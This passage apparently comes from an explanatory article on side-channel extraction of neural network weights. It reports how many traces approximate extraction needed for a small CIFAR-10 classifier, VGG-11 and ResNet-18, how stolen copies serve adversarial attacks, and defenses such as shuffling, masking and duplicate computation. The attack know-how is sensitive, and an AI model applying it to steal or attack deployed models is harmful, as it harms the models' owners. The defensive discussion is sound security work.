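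*SNIFF* argues that reconnaissance needs exact extraction because adversarial examples often lie close to a decision boundary, where a small error in a weight could change the label. This may happen for individual images, but Qaiss and colleagues found that, on average, adversarial examples built on the approximate copy fooled the victim about as often as those built on a perfect copy. They call such copies functionally equivalent for these purposes, but they measured accuracy and attack success, not agreement on every input.

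Exact bits would matter to someone who wanted to prove that two model files are identical or needed the same label on every borderline input. For further training, the right order and scale of the weights probably matter more, since an owner's later updates would still fit a copy with small errors.

Even an approximate copy takes more traces as networks get deeper. The table gives the number of noise-free traces Qaiss and colleagues needed to match the victim's accuracy.

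| Victim | Layers | Weights | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 cost over $5,000 in computing. An attacker who recovers only the first layers can still keep them and train the rest. This took much less data than training a whole substitute and produced better adversarial examples.

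### Protecting the device

Owners can make traces harder to use by shuffling the order of the multiplications on every run, or by masking, which combines the hidden values with random numbers. Both slow the model down. For 16-bit networks, Horvath and colleagues suggest starting each running sum with the bias instead of zero, which slows the model less. The attacker must then guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion.

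A chip can defend against faults by doing each calculation twice and comparing the results, or by using a sensor to detect the disturbance. Encrypting the PCIe traffic would stop Zhu and colleagues' attack, but not a probe held over the graphics processor, because the processor still has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them.
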